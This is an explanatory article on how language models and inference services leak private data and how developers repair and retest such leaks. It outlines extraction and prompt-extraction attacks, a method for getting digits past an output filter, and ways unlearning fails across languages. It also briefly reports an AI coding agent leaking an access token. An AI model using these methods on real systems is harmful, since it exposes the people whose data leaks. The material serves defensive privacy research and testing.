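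Much of the extracted data comes from public web pages, which an attacker can find more easily and reliably with a search engine than with a language model. For this data, attacking the model helps only if the page has disappeared or is hard to find.

Some researchers therefore think memorised data gets too much attention. The abstract of *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 machine-learning workshop, calls for better threat models in research on privacy and security. It says recent benchmarks suggest that whether models share private data from their context is a more pressing question than whether they repeat their training data. This is a judgement about research priorities, and the abstract gives no figures for the harm either kind of leak has caused.

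### True and invented answers

Nazare and colleagues knew the right answer to every prompt. An attacker wouldn't, and most of the models' answers were wrong. For the attacks in French, German, Italian and Spanish, the researchers counted how many answers contained a contact detail of any kind, right or wrong. Dividing the correct answers by this total gives the share that an attacker could have relied on. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B in French:

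| Contact detail | Answers containing one | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handle | 2,284 | 492 | 21.5% |
| Email address | 2,370 | 195 | 8.2% |
| Phone number | 2,108 | 111 | 5.3% |

An attacker who collected the phone numbers would have to check about 19 of them to find a correct one. The share of phone numbers that were correct never rose above 5.5 per cent, and GPT-Neo 2.7B, attacked in French, produced 938 numbers, of which four were correct. Twitter handles were correct more often, with a share of at least 13.4 per cent in all 28 combinations of model and language.

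An attacker who has the original English wording would do better. Llama 3.2 3B produced 388 correct phone numbers from 3,000 English passages. The study doesn't report how many phone numbers the model produced in total for English, but if the total was about the same as for French, roughly 18 per cent were correct.

A model's wrong answers hinder an attacker less when they are easy to check. Checking a Twitter handle may take only a look at the profile, while checking a phone number may take a call that alerts the victim. A program can test a password or an access key in seconds. Invented answers therefore protect phone numbers much better than they protect credentials.

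The threat also depends on the attacker's goal. For someone looking for a particular person, a 1 in 19 chance is far better than dialling at random. A scammer who will call anyone gains nothing from a model, since any list of working numbers would do.

Attackers can also rank the answers before checking any. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes such an attack on system prompts. The researchers wrote five queries by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. They sent all 105 to the target model, estimated how likely each output was to be the true prompt, and chose the most likely one. Recovering a prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

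This works well for system prompts because the true text is in the model's context every time. A model can be consistently wrong about memorised data, however. In the attack on the genomic model Evo 2, fewer than one in ten groups of near-identical outputs matched the training data that the researchers checked.

### Combining prompts and models

More and colleagues argue that most studies underestimate attackers by testing one prompt on one model. Developers release models in several sizes and update them regularly, so an attacker can try many prompts on many versions and needs only one attempt to work. They therefore count a text as extracted if any prompt recovers it from any version.

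Combining attempts recovers more text than the strongest attack alone, because weaker attacks recover some text that it misses. A longer prompt extracts more text overall, but some passages come out only with a shorter one. Similarly, large models memorise more than small ones, but earlier research found that up to 10 per cent of what smaller models had memorised was missing from larger ones.

To measure the effect, More and colleagues used copies of Pythia saved at different points in training. They drew 100,000 sequences from the first 100,000 training steps and tested only copies saved at step 100,000 or later, so every copy had trained on every sequence. Combining the copies raised the extraction rate to more than 1.5 times that of any single copy. Varying two factors at once, such as prompt length and model size, raised the rate to two to three times that of their standard test. Varying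 a third factor raised it further, but by less.

They also tested 2,000 pieces of personal data from Pythia's training set. They gave the models the text before each piece and counted it as recovered if it appeared anywhere in the next 100 tokens. The best single model recovered 22 per cent of them. Combining models of different sizes raised this to 31 per cent, and combining saved copies raised it to 33 per cent.

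Query limits would do little to stop such an attacker. More and colleagues note that in September 2024, a customer on OpenAI's $5 tier could send GPT-3.5 3,500 queries a minute, or about five million a day. However, the gains may be smaller for commercial chatbots, which, unlike Pythia, have had chat training. Pythia's saved copies also come from a single training run, whereas a company may change the training data between commercial versions.

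Combining models also adds wrong answers. More and colleagues list five sizes of Pythia in their set-up. If each size gave one answer to each of the 2,000 prompts and no two answers agreed, about 620 of the 10,000 answers would be correct, or 6 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the best single model. The real share would be higher because the models often agree, but the attacker would still have more answers to check. More and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They checked every output against the true record, while a real attacker would have to pay for the extra queries and for verifying the results.

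The argument that an attacker needs only one success is strongest for credentials, because a program can test them. An attacker who wants any working key to any company's cloud account can have the program try 10,000 candidates and ignore the failures. A particular person's address is harder to confirm, because the attacker can't check 10,000 houses.

### Working credentials in public datasets

A model can leak credentials only if its training data contained some, and public datasets contain many. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding exposed secrets, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

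Some of these credentials give access to far more than a single account. Ayrey estimates that one gave access to personal data on about 3.7 per cent of the world's population. The scan also found 349 working access tokens for GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Of these, 223 allowed full changes to their owners' code, so a thief could have altered software that other people install. The scan found another 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects, some of which appeared to belong to healthcare and payment applications.

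Many of the others were worth little. Truffle found 8,594 working database logins, but the names of the databases suggest that most belonged to tutorials and hobby projects. The databases that used MongoDB software had a median size of only 2.8 megabytes.

Truffle has a commercial interest in alarming figures, and its report appeared on a page that advertises product demonstrations. Its count is still more credible than a count of text that merely looks like a password, because the company tested whether the credentials worked. It also reported finding no working tokens for npm or PyPI, two services that distribute software packages, even though that result doesn't help its case.

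The scan doesn't show that any model memorised these credentials. A developer may not have used a particular dataset, or may have removed the credentials before training. A model that did train on a key may not have memorised it, especially if the key appeared only once. Some keys appeared more than once. In one case, someone pasted code containing a Brazilian lending company's working Amazon key into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public research dataset, and about 18 copies then appeared in other datasets. Only testing a model trained on that data could show whether the model memorised the key.

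An attacker who wants these keys can download the public datasets and search them, as Truffle did, instead of extracting the keys from a model. The search finds exact copies, whereas a model may also output invented keys. Extraction from a model is more useful for secrets in data that a developer has never published, such as its users' conversations.

### The Dragos experiment

Private data in a prompt also passes through the computers of the company that runs the model, and outsiders can steal it there. Many businesses send their requests to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. They often do this through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many providers.

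HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, led an experiment to find out who was reading such prompts. From July to November 2026, the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). These were canaries, so if anyone opened a link or tried a key, the team knew which prompt that person had read.

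*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reports that attackers had broken into at least three providers, the first in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every bait request that Dragos sent during several short periods in late October. These requests contained about 200 Amazon keys. The attackers tried some of the keys within hours, then searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add their own users. Constantin reports that Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests, which the providers were processing at the same time.

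Privacy settings gave little protection. Many providers offer zero data retention, meaning they don't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests used this setting. Moore points out that a privacy setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside the system.

Some people read users' prompts without breaking into anything. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, describes a marketplace that routes each request to the cheapest seller. Some sellers offered models at low prices, recorded the requests and searched them for secrets. They appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections, who opened the secret links they found in a browser and tried the passwords by hand. Another router secretly sent part of its customers' traffic to this marketplace.

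Dragos also found that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory, which it didn't name, had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to the laboratory's models. One link appeared in a company chat 24 days after the request, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax explained similar behaviour on 24 November. MiniMax said its security monitoring had collected links from some requests and automatically opened some of them. It has since switched this off for the affected traffic, and it found no sign that outsiders had seen the rest of the prompts.

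On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the connections through which providers offer particular models. Some of the withdrawals were precautionary, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. Cornelißen points out that neither company has said whether they are the three that attackers had entered.

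Because Dragos named no providers, readers can't check its findings case by case. However, two providers have confirmed attacks on their systems. Together AI disclosed that an AI coding agent had put an access token into a public GitHub project. Someone used the token to download stored samples of customers' prompts, then searched them for credentials. Phala reported that an attacker had taken over one of its servers and, from 21 October to 8 November, could read requests while the server processed them.

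Three breaches is a minimum for the services Dragos tested, because the experiment could detect only thieves who used the bait keys, not those who just copied the prompts. The figure also can't be used to estimate a breach rate for the industry, because the team chose widely used services rather than a random sample.

### Why a test of the model would have missed the thefts

Cornelißen reports that in the largest breach, the attackers even copied requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the model could not have leaked them. The attackers were reading requests as they arrived at the provider, and the model's weights, refusals and answers made no difference.

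A red team that questioned the model would have received normal answers throughout. The online shop's test with invented addresses has the same limitation. If the shop used one of the breached providers, its chatbot could pass the test while a thief copied every order record that entered the context. An invented address is also poor bait, because a thief can keep or sell it without the shop noticing. A fake login or a monitored email account is better, since any attempt to use it alerts the owner.

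The thieves obtained the same kind of data that an attacker hopes to extract from a model's context, and in a better form. Each stolen prompt was complete, accurate and recent, and the thieves did not have to separate real keys from invented ones. Strictly speaking, though, neither these thefts nor the open storage bucket at 302.ai was a leak from a model, and the thieves had more access than an adversarial outsider.

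Breaking into a provider isn't an easier route for every outsider, because many lack the skill. Some routes take very little skill. The marketplace sellers, for example, only had to offer a low price and wait. Prompt injection can also reach current data without a break-in, although the attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT and Grok were demonstrations by researchers.

### Criminal extraction of memorised data

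Researchers carried out the extractions that Nazare, More and their colleagues describe. Neither their studies nor the accounts of the Dragos experiment report a confirmed case of criminals extracting memorised training data from a language model.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no such crime has happened, because one would be hard to notice. Someone who gets a call from a scammer can't tell whether their number came from a model, a stolen customer list or an old web page. The attacker's queries may look like ordinary use, and someone who has downloaded the weights can run the attack without leaving any record with the developer. Even the owners of the three providers that were broken into didn't notice until Dragos contacted them.

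A better reason to think such attacks are rare is that attackers often have easier sources of data. A criminal who can search public datasets for working keys, or steal complete prompts from a provider, has little reason to sift through a model's output for the few details that are real. That would change if the model were the only way to reach the data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on patients' records and release the weights while keeping the records secure. An attacker could then query the model without limit and would have no easier source.

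## What repairs a leak, and does a passed retest show that it is gone?

Suppose the hospital's testers extract a patient's phone number from the fine-tuned model before anyone else can download it. The hospital can remove the number from the model, most reliably by deleting it from the records and training again. Or it can leave the number in the weights and stop the model from outputting it, either by training the model to refuse or by adding a filter. Either repair can make the testers' attack fail, but only removal still protects the patient if someone finds another way to ask or fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing.

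A blocked attack is weak evidence that the data is gone from the model. Refusal training makes a refusal the most likely start to an answer, but if the answer starts differently, the digits of a memorized phone number may be as likely to follow as they were before the training.

| Repair | What it changes | Protection if an attacker has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | What the model trains on | Full, for whatever the developer removed |
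| Differential privacy | How much the model can learn from one record | Full, within the limits of the guarantee |
| Unlearning | The weights, after training | Partial and hard to verify |
| Refusal training | How the model responds to requests | Weak |
| Output filter | Which outputs reach the user | None |
| Access check | Which documents enter the context | Not needed, as the documents aren't in the weights |

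### Cleaning the data before training

Developers can reduce leakage by removing duplicates from training data, because models memorise repeated text more readily. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured the effect of repetition by fine-tuning four small models on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text before a contact detail and counted a success if the detail appeared anywhere in the output.

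Google's Gemma 2 2B revealed 46.9 per cent of the details that had five copies in the training data and 88.1 per cent of those that had ten. For Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 16.4 and 64.4 per cent. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none of the details that had ten copies, but 61.7 per cent of those that had 50. A number of copies that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another. The models went through the data three times during training, so ten copies meant 30 exposures.

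Each level of repetition used different contact details, and some may have been easier to memorise. To rule this out, the researchers tested Gemma 2 2B again with the same 50 details at every level. It revealed none of them with one copy, 36 per cent with five and 90 per cent with ten. In this test, reducing ten copies to one would have prevented all the leaks.

Removing duplicate passages takes little work, but it doesn't help if a patient's number appears in 20 differently worded letters. The hospital then has to find and delete the number in each letter. Nazare and colleagues note that tools for removing personal data work poorly on the huge, uncurated collections that developers use for pre-training. The tools may also delete useful information, such as the hospital's switchboard number.

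### Differential privacy

Cleaning the training data protects only what a developer recognises as sensitive, while differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single record, sensitive or not.

Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, give the standard definition. A random procedure M, such as a training run, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in exactly one datapoint, and for any set S of possible results:

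Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D includes a patient's record and D′ doesn't, and S contains every model from which a certain attack would recover her phone number. The inequality limits how much her record can increase the attack's chance of success. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4. An attack that would succeed by luck once in a million tries without her record could then succeed at most about 7.4 times in a million with it, plus δ.

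The term δ, which the table leaves out, allows for rare outcomes in which the limit set by ε fails. If δ were 0.00001, it would add ten in a million to the limit, more than the rest of the limit, so developers try to make δ very small.

| ε | e^ε | Highest chance of success for an attack that would otherwise succeed once in a million tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
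| 5 | 148 | 148 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | About 1 in 335 |
| 16 | 8.9 million | No useful limit |

The guarantee is much weaker for facts that are easy to guess. An attacker who tosses a coin to guess whether a patient smokes is right half the time. With ε at 2, including her record could raise that success rate to about 93 per cent. This figure comes from applying the inequality to the attacker's failures.

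To train a model privately, the developer changes how the program updates the weights. For each example in a batch, the program calculates the change to the weights that the example calls for, and limits the size of that change, a step called clipping. It then averages the changes and adds random noise:

update = (1/B) × (sum of clipped changes) + (σ/B) × random noise

B is the number of examples in the batch, and σ sets the amount of noise. Clipping limits the influence of each example, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, so private training needs very large batches.

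Noor and colleagues tested clipping with and without noise. For each model and kind of training, they tried to extract 800 contact details in each of three training runs, for a total of 2,400 attempts. They also measured accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. One of the models, VaultGemma, had already undergone private pre-training.

| Model | Details extracted, ordinary training | Details extracted, clipping only | Details extracted, clipping and noise (ε = 5) | MNLI accuracy, ordinary training | MNLI accuracy, ε = 5 |
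|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 831 | 364 | 0 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,096 | 691 | 0 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 175 | 218 | 0 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 129 | 109 | 0 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Clipping alone was unreliable and increased leakage from Gemma 3. With noise added, none of the 9,600 attempts succeeded, and a further test with ten random outputs per detail recovered nothing. But accuracy fell sharply. VaultGemma scored 32.4 per cent on MNLI, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers.

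A developer who tuned the training for privacy would probably lose less accuracy than Noor and colleagues did. They used the same settings for every kind of training, including batches of only 64 examples, whereas VaultGemma's developers used about 518,000 in pre-training. Those settings may also make the privacy result look better than it is, because a model that has learned little from its training data can't leak much of it.

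### VaultGemma and the unit of protection

Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025. It was then the largest open-weight model trained entirely with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

These numbers mean little without the unit they apply to, which may be a sequence of tokens, a document or all the data about one person. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, explain that if a private fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. But if many sequences contain the fact, they write, the model will generally be able to provide it.

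The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of units that contain the same information. Some documents appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data, and Google counted repeated sequences as separate units. For a fact in seven sequences, ε rises from 2 to 14, which would allow the attacker's chance to grow about a million-fold. Actual protection can be much better than this worst case. With ε at 5 for each example, the guarantee is effectively worthless for a phone number with 50 copies, yet Noor and colleagues extracted none of these numbers.

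The hospital should protect all of a patient's records together, because several visits may produce records with the same phone number. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data together, instead of each sequence separately, when a developer can tell which user each sequence came from.

Google also ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages. VaultGemma reproduced none of the continuations, either exactly or with up to 10 per cent of the text changed. The earlier Gemma models were trained without differential privacy, and all of them had some detectable memorisation. That includes Gemma 2, which used the same mix of data after Google had filtered out some personal information.

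The technical report compares VaultGemma's quality with that of Gemma 3 1B and the much older GPT-2. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Private training may not be the only reason these models trail Gemma 3, which also benefited from newer training methods.

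No larger model trained privately from scratch seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) still described it in January as the first such model with 1 billion weights, and researchers were still using it as their example of private pre-training in the autumn. One reason may be the amount of computing required. Sinha and McKenna found that, for a given amount of computing, private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training.

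Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, an automatic checker found support for 37.7 per cent of the model's claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 per cent after private fine-tuning with ε at 8. The model had scored 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning, so private fine-tuning had apparently taught it nothing useful about these topics. For science articles, the supported share was 56.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 53.5 per cent after private fine-tuning, a smaller loss. Human judges also found more unsupported claims under private training, even with ε at 16.

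Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. If the hospital starts with a model pre-trained without differential privacy, an outsider may still extract what that model memorised in pre-training. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. Buyers should therefore ask for ε, δ, the unit of data protected and the stage of training the guarantee covers. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* partly because a vendor might promise that nobody could ever be re-identified from a database.

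A major advantage of private training over refusals and filters is that it protects the weights themselves. For the data it covers, the guarantee therefore holds even against someone who has downloaded the weights, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains. Private training still permits some leakage, and Al Mamun and colleagues recovered poisoned targets from privately trained models by ranking candidate secrets.

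### Unlearning and refusal training

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set, without harming its other abilities. Retraining from scratch without the data is more reliable but usually too expensive for a large model. It would be less expensive for the hospital, which can return to the model it started with and repeat only the fine-tuning.

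In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested a method that is also a form of refusal training. They fine-tuned models on questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, then selected two authors for the models to forget. For each question about those two, they trained the models to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the true answer. They carried out the fine-tuning, unlearning and questioning in different combinations of English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

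The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B when questioned in the language in which it had learned the facts. A score of 100 would mean that every answer matched the truth in meaning.

| Language of the original facts | Before unlearning | After unlearning in the same language | After unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 |
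| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 |

*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning affects mainly the language in which the developer applies it, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French. A developer who unlearned a Russian fact in English and retested only in English could therefore conclude that the fact was gone while Russian speakers could still obtain it.

Even unlearning in the right language didn't erase the facts. Xiang and colleagues compared the model's internal values before and after unlearning, and found that most of the change was in the later layers, which turn meaning into words. Reversing this change while the model was running, without further training, recovered 50 per cent of the unlearned knowledge from Qwen and 90 per cent from Gemma 2 9B.

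The recovery shows that much of the knowledge was still in the weights, but it isn't a practical attack as it stands. The researchers needed the model from before unlearning to calculate the change, and an attacker who had that model could question it directly.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested other unlearning methods in 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned models on facts in one language, then applied unlearning in that language until at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuning's effect was gone. They then measured how much of the effect remained in the other languages, on a scale where 0 per cent matches a model that never trained on the facts and 100 per cent means unlearning made no difference.

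| Unlearning method | Other languages in which at least 90% of the effect had gone | Effect remaining in the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| SimNPO | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| RMU | 18.0% | 75.4% |

These percentages are relative to what the model had learned in each language, which was often little. Fine-tuning raised the average probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the original language, but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language. Most of the remaining access is therefore weak, but an attacker needs only one language in which it is strong.

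An unlearned fact can still leak when the question is written in a different script. Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn a fact using questions in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the correct answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but for the same question in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language did more damage to other facts and to the quality of the models' writing. They propose instead unlearning in a few languages that are likely to affect many others. This reduced the remaining access by between 7.8 and 27.3 per cent compared with a simpler way of choosing the languages, so much of it would still remain.

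Unlearning can also go too far. GradDiff made the correct answers less likely, on average, than they were for a model that had never trained on the facts. An attacker comparing possible answers might notice that one is suspiciously unlikely and infer that the developer had tried to remove it.

### Output filters

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It may look for text formatted like a phone number, or compare the answer with a list of protected passages. Filters are quick to install and don't require retraining, but they recognise only the forms their designers anticipated. In EchoLeak, for example, Microsoft's filter missed one way of writing a link. A stricter filter also blocks more harmless text, such as the hospital's public number.

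A filter that blocks training text can also reveal what is in the training data. If an attacker gets the model to repeat a sentence and the service blocks the output, the sentence was probably in that data. The attacker can therefore perform membership inference without access to the model's probabilities.

Such a filter could even reveal a secret the model hasn't memorised. Suppose the filter blocks any run of 50 tokens that occurs in the training data, each digit is one token, and the attacker knows the 49 tokens before a ten-digit phone number. The attacker asks the model to repeat those 49 tokens followed by a guess at the first digit. Only the correct digit triggers the filter. The attacker then drops the first token, adds the digit just found and guesses the next. Finding all ten digits takes at most 100 guesses, compared with ten billion possible numbers.

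The attack depends on the attacker knowing the exact preceding text and on the model repeating it accurately. A service can make the attack harder by limiting repeated requests and not saying why it blocked an answer, but any visible difference between blocked and unblocked text gives the attacker some information.

### Weights that people have downloaded

Filters don't help once an attacker has the weights, because the attacker can run the model without the filters. Skow and colleagues make the same point about safeguards that operate while a model is in use.

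A developer can't recall the weights either. They are ordinary files, and each copy works without contacting the developer. If the hospital finds the leak after release, it can publish a repaired model and ask websites to remove the old one, but anyone who kept a copy can keep attacking it.

Publishing a repaired version could even help an attacker who also has the original. The attacker could ask both models the same questions and look for answers that changed, which might show what the hospital had tried to remove. The hospital therefore needs to do its most thorough testing before release.

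### Access checks before documents reach the model

The best repair for the online shop's chatbot is to let it search only the logged-in customer's orders, so Ms Hall's address never enters another customer's conversation.

Unlike a refusal, this check doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The main work is keeping the permissions correct, since the check won't help if someone has accidentally shared a private file with the whole company.

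An access check doesn't stop prompt injection, because the victim's assistant is allowed to read the victim's files. The company must also restrict where the assistant can send data and what an outsider's text can make it do.

Differential privacy is a poor substitute for access checks. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the similarity scores that a search system uses to find relevant documents. In one test, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 55.5 per cent without noise to 39.4 per cent with ε at 1. With ε at 100, accuracy was between 52.3 and 55.0 per cent, but an ε that large guarantees almost no privacy. An access check leaves the search unchanged for documents that a user is allowed to read.

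### What a good retest contains

Testers should first repeat the original attack. If it still works, the repair has failed. They should then try new attacks designed to get around the repair. If the repair was refusal training, for example, they could try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning. If the developer plans to release the weights, testers need to attack the weights as well as the chat window.

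A retest should cover the language of the original data, other languages that the model handles well, and some that it handles badly. Skow and colleagues found that most of the languages in which unlearning worked worst had little training text, but Russian and Chinese were also consistently difficult. Testers should also vary the script and wording of their questions, and ask questions in one language while requesting answers in another. Of the 25 kinds of rephrasing that Skow and colleagues tried, changes to modal verbs, such as "can" or "might", left the correct answer most accessible in all three families of models.

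Testers should try to extract the data itself rather than rely on statistical signs of memorisation. Noor and colleagues tested whether such signs could predict which contact details a model would reveal. Canary exposure had an AUC of 0.689, where 0.5 is chance, and a recent membership inference method had an AUC of only 0.544. A developer who retested only the details with the worst scores would miss many that leak.

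The number of tries limits what a pass can show. If 3,000 independent tries all fail, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the attack succeeds less than about once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 tries would still almost certainly succeed at least once.

Testers also need a comparison to show whether the remaining probability of a secret is unusual. Skow and colleagues use a model that had the same training without the data:

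remaining access = (p repaired − p never trained) / (p original − p never trained)

Here p is the average probability of the correct answer. Suppose p was 0.80 before the repair, is 0.10 afterwards, and would be 0.02 for a model that never trained on the data. Then about 10 per cent of the access remains. Developers of very large models rarely have such a comparison model, but the hospital could make one by fine-tuning without the patient's records.

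The retest should also include ordinary questions, because a model that produces nonsense will pass a leakage test. Testers must use the exact version that the developer will release. Noor and colleagues found that the number of copies at which a model first leaked could change between training runs.

The report should state the limits of the retest. The hospital might report that 12 kinds of attack in eight languages, with 3,000 tries each, recovered none of 200 patients' phone numbers from the release version, and that nobody tested attacks that involve further training. To promise that a patient's number isn't in the weights, the hospital would need evidence about the training, such as records showing that the number was in neither the original model's training data nor the fine-tuning data.
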